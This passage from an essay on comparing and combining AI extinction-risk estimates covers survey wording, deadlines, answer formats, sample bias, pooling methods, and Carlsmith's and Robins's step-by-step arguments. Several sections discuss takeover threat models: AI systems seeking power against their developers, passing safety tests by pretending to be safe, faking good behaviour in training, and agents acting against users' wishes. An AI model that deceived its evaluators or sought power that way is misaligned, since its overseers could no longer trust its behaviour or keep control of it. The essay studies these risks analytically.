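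The word "catastrophe" causes the same trouble. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that a catastrophe there meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing one by 2030. The tournament's definition of catastrophe required the deaths of a tenth of the world's population within five years, roughly 800 times as many people as a million. IDM's article also mentions the tournament's 3% for extinction, and a hurried reader might mistake the gap between the figures for a large increase in experts' worry since 2022.

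The size of a disagreement depends on the event being forecast. The tournament's experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%, a sixfold difference. For the deaths of a tenth of humanity from any cause by the same date, the figures were 20% and 9%, about a twofold difference.

AI Impacts asks about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who expects humans to survive but live permanently under machine rule should count that outcome here, but not in the tournament. This difference alone should make the AI Impacts figures higher.

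### The date

Between the 2030 and 2100 questions, the superforecasters' median rises 3,800-fold and the AI experts' rises 150-fold. The experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. Quoting only the 2030 figures would therefore make the two groups look further apart than quoting the later ones.

People without special training also give higher probabilities for later deadlines. *Public opinion about existential risk* reports that 395 people in the United States gave median estimates of 1%, 5% and 20% for human extinction from any cause within 50, 100 and 500 years. If the yearly risk never changed, 1% over 50 years would mean about 2% over 100 and 10% over 500. Either they expected the risk to rise over time or they weren't working from any consistent yearly figure.

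Many publicly stated probabilities have no deadline. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% in an interview, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he attached no date. A probability without a date covers the whole future, so it can't be lower than the same person's probability for any particular date. Irving could report 50% and Hubinger "more than 10% within the next decade" even if they agreed about everything.

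"Within the next decade" is itself a slippery deadline. It meant 2032 when the tournament was running and means 2036 now.

### What the question takes for granted

Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all* lists this figure alongside Irving's, and most people would read it as the more alarming of the two, even though it is conditional. If Williams thought there was only a 20% chance that nobody would intervene, the scenario would add 14 percentage points to his headline probability.

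The other common assumption is that powerful AI arrives. In 2022, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely various outcomes would be if high-level machine intelligence existed, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. A researcher who doubts that such machines will ever arrive should usually give a lower figure when the question doesn't assume they exist.

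The study of 272 experts shows how much an assumption can matter when the people and the event stay the same. IDM reports that 18 of the 24 risks were above a 10% chance of catastrophe in one scenario, but only five were when participants assumed people would take cost-effective precautions.

When a question states no assumptions, people supply their own. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that some optimistic forecasters must be counting on governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI, as Carla was.

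### The form of the answer

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they asked for percentages, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same sample ten probabilities to compare with, including

- 1 in 2 for tails on a fair coin,
- 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning,
- 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States,

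and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause was now 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI it was 1 in 30 million. Since 2% is 1 in 50, the new way of asking had made AI extinction 600,000 times less likely.

The organisers changed the answer format and added a list of rare events at the same time, and either change could have lowered the answers. People typing a percentage may rarely consider anything below 1%, while "1 in X" brings lotteries to mind. But the listed events may also have pulled the answers down towards their own probabilities. To separate the two effects, someone would have to show one group the same examples written as percentages, and ask another group for "1 in X" after showing them only fairly common events. Until then, neither median deserves much trust, especially since most of these people probably had no figure in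 mind before they were asked.

The organisers didn't run this test on the tournament's participants, so we don't know whether experts respond the same way. The participants had thought about the subject for longer and were more used to small probabilities, so the format would presumably affect them less. But even a far smaller effect would matter. If asking for "1 in X" lowered the AI experts' median only tenfold, it would fall from 3% to 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters' estimate.

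Other formats lose information in other ways. If the lowest range on a form were 0 to 5%, someone who put the risk at one in a million would tick the same box as someone who put it at 4%. In 2022 AI Impacts made researchers divide 100% among several outcomes, so anyone who thought extinction had a one-in-a-million chance had to enter 0.0001% and split the other 99.9999% among the remaining outcomes. Rounding to 0% or 1% would be much easier.

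Surveys that take answers in words can't be compared with any of these. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether AI capable of improving itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found this very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. "Plausible" is vague, and the question is about whether a major risk will exist, so someone could be certain that it will while putting the chance of a catastrophe at 5%.

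### Wording in the AI Impacts surveys

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace has led the AI Impacts survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 participants. The newest edition came out in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. According to Hanania, a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. The high answers pull the mean well above the median.

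The median had doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few people change their minds. Across the three versions of the question in the newest survey, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%.

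The three versions differ slightly in wording, which moderately affected the answers in 2023. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's a Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the version, gave extinction or severe disempowerment a more than 10% chance. Only 38% gave "extremely bad" outcomes that much. This share should be at least as high as the others, because extinction is one of the extremely bad outcomes and can't be more likely than all of them together.

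The most striking effect is on forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. In the newest survey, researchers expected high-level machine intelligence to become more likely than not by 2042. When the question was instead about machines being able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions seem to mean almost the same thing, since occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definitions and phrasing may explain part of it. Until somebody explains the gap, the claim that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2042" depends on which of the two questions is used.

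### Who answers

Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about who joins the field applies most strongly to AI safety, which attracts people who already fear a catastrophe. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That is two and a half times the latest AI Impacts median, even though the summit's question had a deadline, which should lower the figure. The attendees know the arguments unusually well, but they also wouldn't have been at the summit if they had found the arguments unconvincing, and we can't tell from their median which of these explains it.

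Interviews have the same weakness. In autumn 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published conversations with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including Irving. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade admits the sample isn't representative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, people with something to say were the most likely to agree, and safety teams are over-represented.

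Large surveys can suffer from selection bias too. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and about 10% replied. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 20% and the other 800 put it at 1%. If 60 of the first group and 40 of the second reply, the response rate is 10% and the median reply is 20%, while the median for all 1,000 is 1%. Nothing suggests that the AI Impacts sample is this lopsided, but we can't rule it out from the response rate alone.

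The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. These researchers would probably expect powerful AI sooner, but they could be either more or less worried about the result. Portfolio adds that the newest survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from.

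Lists of published p(doom)s also leave out many sceptics because they won't give a number. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has declined to give an exact probability, though he says an asteroid is more likely than AI to wipe out humanity. Such a list will therefore have too few low estimates, and its average will be higher than the average among informed people.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between the tournament participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, so we can't avoid the problem by trusting whichever group has forecast best.

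### Independent impressions and borrowed ones

An independent impression is the probability a person would give based on the arguments alone, before adjusting for what others believe. Most people adjust, and often they should. A doctor who has spent an afternoon reading about AI would be unwise to ignore everyone who has studied it for ten years. Hanania observes that deferring to experts works well when they agree, but the AI Impacts answers go as high as 100%.

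Counting adjusted views as independent impressions gives some people's opinions too much weight. Suppose Priya's independent impression is 20% and Quentin's is 2%. Out of respect for Priya, Quentin moves halfway towards her and tells people 11%. Priya takes this for his independent impression and moves halfway towards it, to 15.5%. Had they exchanged independent impressions, both would have ended up at 11%. Priya's own opinion makes up three quarters of her new figure, because Quentin's 11% already gave her view half the weight. This could happen thousands of times in a field where everyone reads the same few famous estimates.

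People can also be wrong about what others think. In the tournament, the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. If they had adjusted towards what they thought was the consensus, their forecasts would have ended up too high.

Few surveys ask for independent impressions. The tournament gave its participants earlier expert estimates to read. The study of 272 experts used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see their peers' reasoning and then revise. This may well improve the answers, but it also means that the revised answers are not 272 independent opinions.

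*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models answered the AI Impacts question, and notes that researchers have already used such answers in place of people's. The 10% figure matches the median in the newest AI Impacts survey. But the models learned from human writing, which presumably includes many articles about earlier surveys, so the match adds little to what the surveys already showed.

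A survey can ask for both figures, starting with the independent impression, before respondents see each other's answers. Someone deciding what to do should generally act on the adjusted figure, while someone averaging many people's answers needs the independent ones.

### Averaging 0.12% and 20%

After a long joint study, a group of AI sceptics stood at 0.12% and a group of worried experts at 20%. There are several ways to combine these into one figure. The arithmetic mean adds them and divides by two:

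(0.12% + 20%) / 2 ≈ 10%

The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root:

√(0.0012 × 0.2) ≈ 0.01549, or about 1.5%

The third method applies the geometric mean to odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% becomes 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and 0.12% stays at roughly 0.0012:

√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173

0.0173 / (1 + 0.0173) ≈ 0.017, or about 1.7%

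The second line turns the odds back into a probability. The same two opinions can average to 10% or to less than 2%, so the choice of average determines whether someone who thinks a policy is worthwhile above a 5% risk would support it.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if you think one of the groups is essentially right and each is equally likely to be right. The multiplication rule then gives half of 0.12% plus half of 20%, or about 10%. This result depends almost entirely on the higher figure. If the sceptics' figure were a thousand times lower, the mean would still be about 10%.

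Geometric means suit a different situation, in which both groups are estimating the same quantity and their errors are multiplicative, so that one group is as likely to be ten times too high as the other is to be ten times too low. A very low estimate has a large effect on a geometric mean. If the sceptics' odds were a thousand times lower, the geometric mean of the odds would drop from 1.7% to about 0.05%.

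If we take the geometric mean of probabilities instead of odds, the combined chances of catastrophe and of avoiding it also fail to add up to 100%. The groups' probabilities of avoiding catastrophe are 99.88% and 80%, which have a geometric mean of 89.4%. Adding the 1.5% for catastrophe gives only about 91%. Using odds gives 1.7% for catastrophe and 98.3% for avoiding it. For a yes-or-no event, taking the geometric mean of odds is the logarithmic pooling that Lohn recommends for experts who have read the same articles.

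Sceptics and worried experts seem to disagree about how the world works, which favours combining their forecasts by taking the arithmetic mean of their probabilities. I would be tempted to average odds instead if two forecasters shared a general picture and differed in the details.

 Even then, nobody has shown that each side has an equal chance of being right.

The median is a common way to combine forecasts from more than two people. It isn't affected by how far the extreme answers are from the rest, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of the tournament's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. That result comes from questions with known answers, so it may not carry over to extinction. A single answer of exactly zero makes any geometric mean zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* leaves zeros out when pooling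 the tournament's forecasts. They made up between 3% and 6% of the answers on each extinction question, mostly from superforecasters, so leaving them out raises the result a little.

All of these rules give misleading results when people copy each other's estimates. If two more people adopt the worried group's 20% without thinking about it, the arithmetic mean of the four figures rises from 10% to 15%, and the geometric mean of the odds rises from 1.7% to 6.2%, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

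### A checklist for two published numbers

Hubinger's estimate and the newest AI Impacts median are both around 10% and appeared in the same month. The questions in the left-hand column can be asked about any pair of figures. If the answers differ in the first three rows, the figures are estimates of different things. If they differ in later rows, the figures may diverge or agree for reasons unrelated to what people believe about AI.

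| Question to ask | AI Impacts, 10% | Hubinger, more than 10% |
|---|---|---|
| What event? | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Death of all humans |
| By when? | No deadline | Within ten years of September 2026 |
| Assuming what? | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |
| In what form did people answer? | A percentage, in a survey | A lower limit, in a post on X |
| Who answered, and who didn't? | Published AI researchers; about nine in ten of those invited didn't reply | One person, who works on AI safety at Anthropic |
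| Is it an independent impression? | Not specified | Not specified |
| How were the answers combined? | Median | Not combined |
| When did they answer? | December 2024 | September 2026 |

Sometimes the differences all point the same way, and the figures can still be compared. Extinction within ten years is one of the outcomes AI Impacts asks about, so Hubinger's answer to its question would also have to be above 10%, and probably well above. He is more worried than the median researcher in the survey, even though the two published figures look almost the same.

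## Breaking the number into the claims behind it

The example in which Ann and Ben both arrive at 20% used only two claims. Most arguments for expecting an AI catastrophe have more steps, and people can accept some of them while doubting others. A decomposition gives each step its own credence, so anyone who disagrees with the total can look for the step they dispute.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is one of the most closely reviewed examples of such a breakdown. Carlsmith wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He estimated the chance that by 2070 people permanently lose power to AI systems they no longer control, and that this drastically reduces the value of humanity's future.

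### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would help. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These are his premises, with his credences in 2021:

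1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build one that won't seek power against people's wishes than one that will but still looks attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. This goes on until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
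6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

From premise 2 onwards, each credence assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The 40% for premise 5, for instance, applies to a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%.

Carlsmith gives reasons for most of these figures. He says premise 2 could be false because collections of specialised systems might do the work without any strategic planning. He puts premise 3 below one half partly because he expects ordinary testing to expose many faulty systems before anyone uses them. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, but he thinks only some systems would have a reason to, and developers would be watching for it. He is more pessimistic about premise 4, since the least cautious developers would probably go ahead and put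 pressure on the rest. On premise 5, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far less severe than everyone being disempowered.

The list also shows which premises would raise his total most if he became certain of them. Becoming certain of one premise alone would change his total to 5.1% divided by his old credence in that premise. Certainty about either premise 3 or premise 5 alone would raise it to almost 13%, while certainty about premise 6 would hardly change it because he was already nearly certain of it.

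Carlsmith doesn't claim much precision. With low or high estimates for every premise, his total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to above 10%. Unlike the original list, the note doesn't give an estimate for each premise, so readers can't tell which estimates changed.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

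Open Philanthropy collected reviews of the draft and published twelve of them with the reviewers' own credences. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to a group of superforecasters. Carlsmith discusses their medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Range among reviewers | Superforecasters' median |
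|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
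| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

The rows for the separate premises leave out Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who merged several of the premises. The row for premise 6 also leaves out one reviewer who seems to have misread that premise.

When credences are multiplied, the ratio between two answers matters more than the difference in percentage points. By that measure, the reviewers differed most on premise 3, where the highest answer was 800 times the lowest, and on premise 5. Both gaps are largely due to the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave premise 3 a 0.1% chance and premise 5 a 0.5% chance. Without him and an anonymous academic who also gave premise 5 almost no chance, the reviewers differed most on premises 1 and 4, where the highest answer was roughly nine times the lowest, and least on premises 2 and 6, where it was roughly twice the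 lowest.

Two of the reviewers, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer, are a real example of Ann and Ben's situation. Both gave a total of 2%, but Wallace put premise 1 at 10% and premise 4 at 95%, while the engineer put them at 90% and 10%. If both learned that APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070, Wallace's figures would imply a risk of about 17% and the engineer's 2.5%. Nearly all the reviews date from before the release of ChatGPT, so either reviewer may answer differently today.

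The superforecasters gave the first half of the argument a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Their medians for premises 1 to 3 multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. For premises 4 to 6, their medians multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They mostly expected dangerous systems to be feasible and tempting, but thought that people would stop them in time. Telling these forecasters that AI is advancing quickly would do little to raise their estimates, since they already agree.

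Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he is unsure how far to trust superforecasters on such distant questions. He also sees premise 6 as largely a question of ethics, where a record of accurate forecasting counts for less. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95% for that premise, the product of their estimates would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%, still far below his.

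### Robins's two estimates

Liam Robins, then a mathematics student at George Washington University, published a breakdown of his probability of doom in June 2025 and revised it in 2026. Both versions use a list of eleven claims that Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, calls the Doom Train. Each claim is a reason to think that doom won't happen, and so a stop where someone who believes it can get off the train. The revised version, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026), combines claims 5 and 6 and gives no figure for claim 11, that worrying about doom is bad reasoning.

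| Claim | First version, June 2025 | Revised, June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level AI isn't coming soon (by 2040) | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4. Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| 5–6. People will spot a dangerous AI and stop it | 20% | 20% | 30% |
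| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 8. People can align superintelligent AI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 9. Aligned AI will bring peace | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10. Unaligned AI will spare us | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Probability of doom from these claims | 30.63% | about 37.5% | 42.22% |

The 2026 total comes from two routes to doom. One begins with an AI that isn't good by nature, tries to take over, and resists every attempt to align it. If human-level AI arrives, the chance of this is

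0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.51

Doom then follows unless the AI is too weak, can't do physical harm, meets people who stop it in time, or spares them:

0.51 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.99 ≈ 0.346

In the remaining 49% of cases the AI isn't hostile, but there is still a 20% chance that the future goes badly, for instance because a dictator controls the AI. That adds 0.49 × 0.20 = 0.098. Robins gives a 95% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2040, so the total is

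0.95 × (0.346 + 0.098) ≈ 0.422

Robins changed three answers in the year before August 2026. He lowered claim 1 because AI agents had improved so much, and claim 4 partly because more intelligent systems still did things that they admitted were wrong. Either change alone would have raised his 37.5% by about four points. He also became more hopeful about stopping a dangerous AI, because a series of alarming but limited incidents had made companies and governments pay attention. That change alone would have lowered the total by three to four points.

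These changes explain little of the rise in his published figure. In 2025 Robins thought the probability from the eleven claims was much too high, so he cut it by 91% by multiplying it by three more numbers: 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters weren't worried, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials didn't seem to be either.

The first post appears under two titles because Robins revised his estimate. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) multiplied a starting figure of 30.63% by 0.09 to get 2.76%. Later that month he read research by Anthropic on AI agents that acted against their users' wishes. He told Shapira, in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, that he had then cut the chance of AI being aligned without special effort from 40% to 15%. That halved claim 7 and raised the starting figure to about 37.5%, which gives 3.38% when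 multiplied by 0.09. Robins apparently then changed the title on his own blog, while copies elsewhere kept the old one.

He called the three numbers Bayes factors, but he multiplied the probability by them, and a Bayes factor should multiply the odds. His method would have reduced even a 100% starting probability of doom to 9%. Multiplying the odds would have given about 5% instead of 3.38%.

In 2026 he called the whole adjustment a mistake. He dropped the factors for failed prophecies and for calm insiders, and took a weighted average of his own figure and the superforecasters' median of 0.88%:

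0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% ≈ 17.42%

Robins's new answers would have given 3.8% with the old adjustment, while his old answers would have given 15.5% with the new one. So at least 12 of the 14 percentage points between 3.38% and 17.42% come from how he treats other people's opinions. He admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the odds geometrically with the same weights gives 4.9%. The superforecasters' 0.88% is also the probability of an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which isn't quite his definition of doom.

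His biggest crux is therefore how far superforecasters deserve trust about AI, which isn't on the Doom Train. Someone who wanted to change his estimate would do better to discuss that than to argue about whether intelligence makes machines good.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for making almost anything look unlikely by breaking it into many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying. He thinks people who do this usually end up with too low a probability. Shapira made a milder version of the point to Robins, warning that his stops weren't independent enough to multiply rigorously.

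One cause is failing to imagine that the earlier stages have really happened. Suppose Rosa thinks there is an even chance that governments and companies will be careless about AI. If they are careless, each of four safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, and if they are careful, each has a 10% chance. When someone asks her about any one safeguard, she rightly says 50%. Multiplying four of these gives

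0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

But the failure of one safeguard is evidence of carelessness, which makes the next failure more likely. Her credence that the second fails, given that the first has, should be 82%, as with the coin of unknown bias. For the third and fourth it should be 89% and 90%:

0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 ≈ 33%

The calculation was wrong by a factor of five, though Rosa answered every question reasonably as she understood it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, had a similar worry about "warning shots", incidents serious enough to frighten people into acting. He thought much of the optimism in different premises depended on such incidents happening.

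People also hesitate to give extreme probabilities. If ten stages are each 99% likely given the ones before, all ten happen about 90% of the time. Someone who never goes above 90% would give each stage at most 90%, and so would put the chance of all ten at no more than about 35%.

The chain can also omit other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases such as developers releasing a dangerous system by accident, or building one out of curiosity when nobody had a strong incentive to. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, reached 30% through the six premises but 35% to 40% for all kinds of existential catastrophe involving AI. The error can be much larger. If Robins had treated his claims as a single chain in which every one must be false for doom to occur, he would have got 6.6% instead of 42.2%, because doom would have required people both to fail at aligning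 AI and to suffer a disaster after succeeding.

Carlsmith accepts that all three problems are real. He replies that estimating the conclusion in one go can also mislead, by hiding how many separate things must happen. A bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and some events do have many requirements. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He concedes that the test is weak, since by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

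Comparing the product with a direct estimate is a better test, and several people gave both. Kokotajlo's credences multiply to 44%, but his overall figure was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median direct estimate was 1%. The fallacy could explain the superforecasters' gap, but multiplying medians can also produce such a gap when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose one forecaster gives two steps 10% and 10%, another gives 90% and 10%, and a third gives 10% and 90%. The median for each step is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. The forecasters' own products are 1%, 9% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

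The fallacy may well have lowered some totals by a factor of two or five, but it can't explain much of the gap between Thorstad and Soares, whose totals differ by a factor of more than three million. Thorstad was willing to use extreme probabilities, since he gave premise 3 a chance of one in a thousand.

### Listing ways to survive

A decomposition can also start from survival. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific obstacles might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research that would make it so. If AI does become that powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

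Suppose Samir gives these chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 50%, each on the assumption that the previous ones have failed. His probability of doom is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 18%

The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, since doom again requires several things to go wrong. But Samir's list makes it easier to see what he is relying on. Obstacles account for 10 percentage points of his 82% chance of survival, a ban for 18, good goals for 36, and detection for 18. If he decided a ban was hopeless, his probability of doom would rise to 22.5%. Carlsmith's list has no separate line for a ban, so a reader can't tell how much of Carlsmith's optimism depends on one.

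This framing still assumes that humanity survives if any one thing goes right. Soares thought Carlsmith had this backwards, and that survival requires many things to go right. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland objects that Carlsmith asks how people might avoid a catastrophe instead of how they might reach a state where one is very unlikely. He thinks this pushes estimates down. Surviving one dangerous system isn't enough if somebody else can build another a year later.

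The estimate can change a great deal depending on whether someone lists the steps required for doom or the steps required for survival. Suppose survival requires researchers to find a reliable method of alignment, every leading company to use it, and governments to stop everyone else from building unsafe systems. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the previous ones happen, gets a 51% chance of survival and a 49% chance of doom. The same person might have agreed with all six of Carlsmith's credences, which give a 5% chance of doom.

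The two answers can't both be right, and neither framing is neutral. Carlsmith also phrased his argument in terms of things turning out well, but he kept the same premises and subtracted each credence from 100%, so it had to give the same answer. Building the survival argument from scratch is a more revealing check. If it puts the chance of survival at 49% and the catastrophe argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, one of them probably omits a route to its outcome or requires a condition that isn't necessary.

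### When the average risk is far above the typical one

So far each step has had a single credence, but people are often unsure what that credence should be. In a 2022 prize entry published under the name Froolow, Bates argued that accounting for this uncertainty changes the overall risk estimate. *Dissolving AI Risk*, a later version of the essay, credits the method to Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to study why nobody has found alien civilisations.

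Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and for each you think the true chance is equally likely to be 1%, 10% or 100%. The middle value is 10%, so the typical risk is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

The average chance for one step is 37%, so if the steps are independent, the average risk is

0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 5.1%

The average is about fifty times the typical value. In 17 of the 27 equally likely combinations, the risk is 0.1% or less. In one combination, all three chances are 100%, so catastrophe is certain. That combination contributes 3.7 of the average's 5.1 percentage points.

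Carlsmith's reviewers show the same pattern. The median of their twelve totals is just under 3%, but the mean is about 17%, because Kokotajlo, Soares and Lifland gave much higher figures than the rest.

Froolow concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, though there is some chance that it is very high. If so, it makes sense to look for evidence of which world we are in. *Dissolving AI Risk* identifies the best early sign as whether alignment turns out to be easy, and recommends shifting research towards that question and away from predicting when powerful AI will arrive.

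The low typical risk isn't reassuring by itself, though. If you had to eat one of 27 biscuits and knew that one was poisoned, you wouldn't be much comforted that the typical biscuit was safe. Someone who accepts the three-step example should report a headline probability of 5.1%, because a credence has to average over the possibilities. A minister deciding whether to pay for a safety measure should also use the average.

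The result also depends on treating the steps as independent, which brings back Rosa's problem. If the three chances moved together, so that all were 1%, all 10% or all 100%, the typical risk would still be 0.1% but the average would rise to 33%. Carlsmith tried sampling from ranges for his own premises and noted that this misses some kinds of correlation. Taking each step's range from different people's answers, as Froolow did, makes the problem worse, because it can combine an optimist's answer to one question with a pessimist's answer to the next, giving a set of beliefs that hardly anyone may hold.

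It isn't obvious what an uncertain probability of a one-off event refers to. "The chance is either 1% or 100%" makes sense if some undiscovered fact decides which, such as how easily training shapes an AI's goals. Research could then tell the two cases apart. But if someone says "between 1% and 100%" because they have no idea, there may be no such fact to find, and dividing the possibilities into safe and dangerous worlds wouldn't help anyone decide what to study. Froolow's argument is therefore most useful when people give a reason for each wide range.

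### A summary that other people can use

A written summary of someone's view should state the event and the deadline, then list each step with a conditional credence, a range, the reason for the credence, and what would change it. It should also allow for routes to the event that the steps omit, and say whether the figures are independent impressions. Writing down a direct estimate of the overall probability before starting helps, because the product of the credences will influence any estimate made afterwards.

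Here is a summary by a hypothetical analyst called Leah, dated October 2026. She estimates the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. She assumes no particular policy, and the figures are her independent impressions.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Credence | Main reason | Range | What would move it |
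|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies build AI that outperforms the best people at research and strategy | 80% | AI agents have improved quickly | 60–95% | Three years without progress on long tasks: down to 50% |
| Companies use a system that would seek power against their wishes | 40% | Training rewards good behaviour, which a system can fake | 15–70% | A test that reliably finds hidden goals: down to 15% |
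| It does great harm before anyone contains it | 25% | People would be watching, but competitors would be in a hurry | 5–60% | Companies keep using a system after it causes a serious incident: up to 40% |
| People never regain control | 50% | Machines can copy themselves, but they depend on factories and power stations that people run | 20–80% | Factories that can run and repair themselves without people: up to 70% |

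Her credences multiply to 4%. She adds two percentage points for other routes, mainly a system that takes over without first doing visible harm, and gets a headline probability of 6%. The low ends of her ranges multiply to 0.09% and the high ends to 32%, before adding anything for other routes. Her direct estimate, which she wrote down first, was 10%. The gap between 6% and 10% is worth recording because she may have failed to imagine the earlier steps coming true, or be worried about something that isn't in the table.

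A colleague who thinks 6% is absurdly high can now look for the line that makes it so high. If they doubt that a system could fake good behaviour, they can argue about that without discussing the factories. If somebody invents a reliable test for hidden goals, Leah has already committed to lowering her second credence to 15%, which reduces the product to 1.5% and her headline probability to 3.5%.

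## Finding a crux between two people

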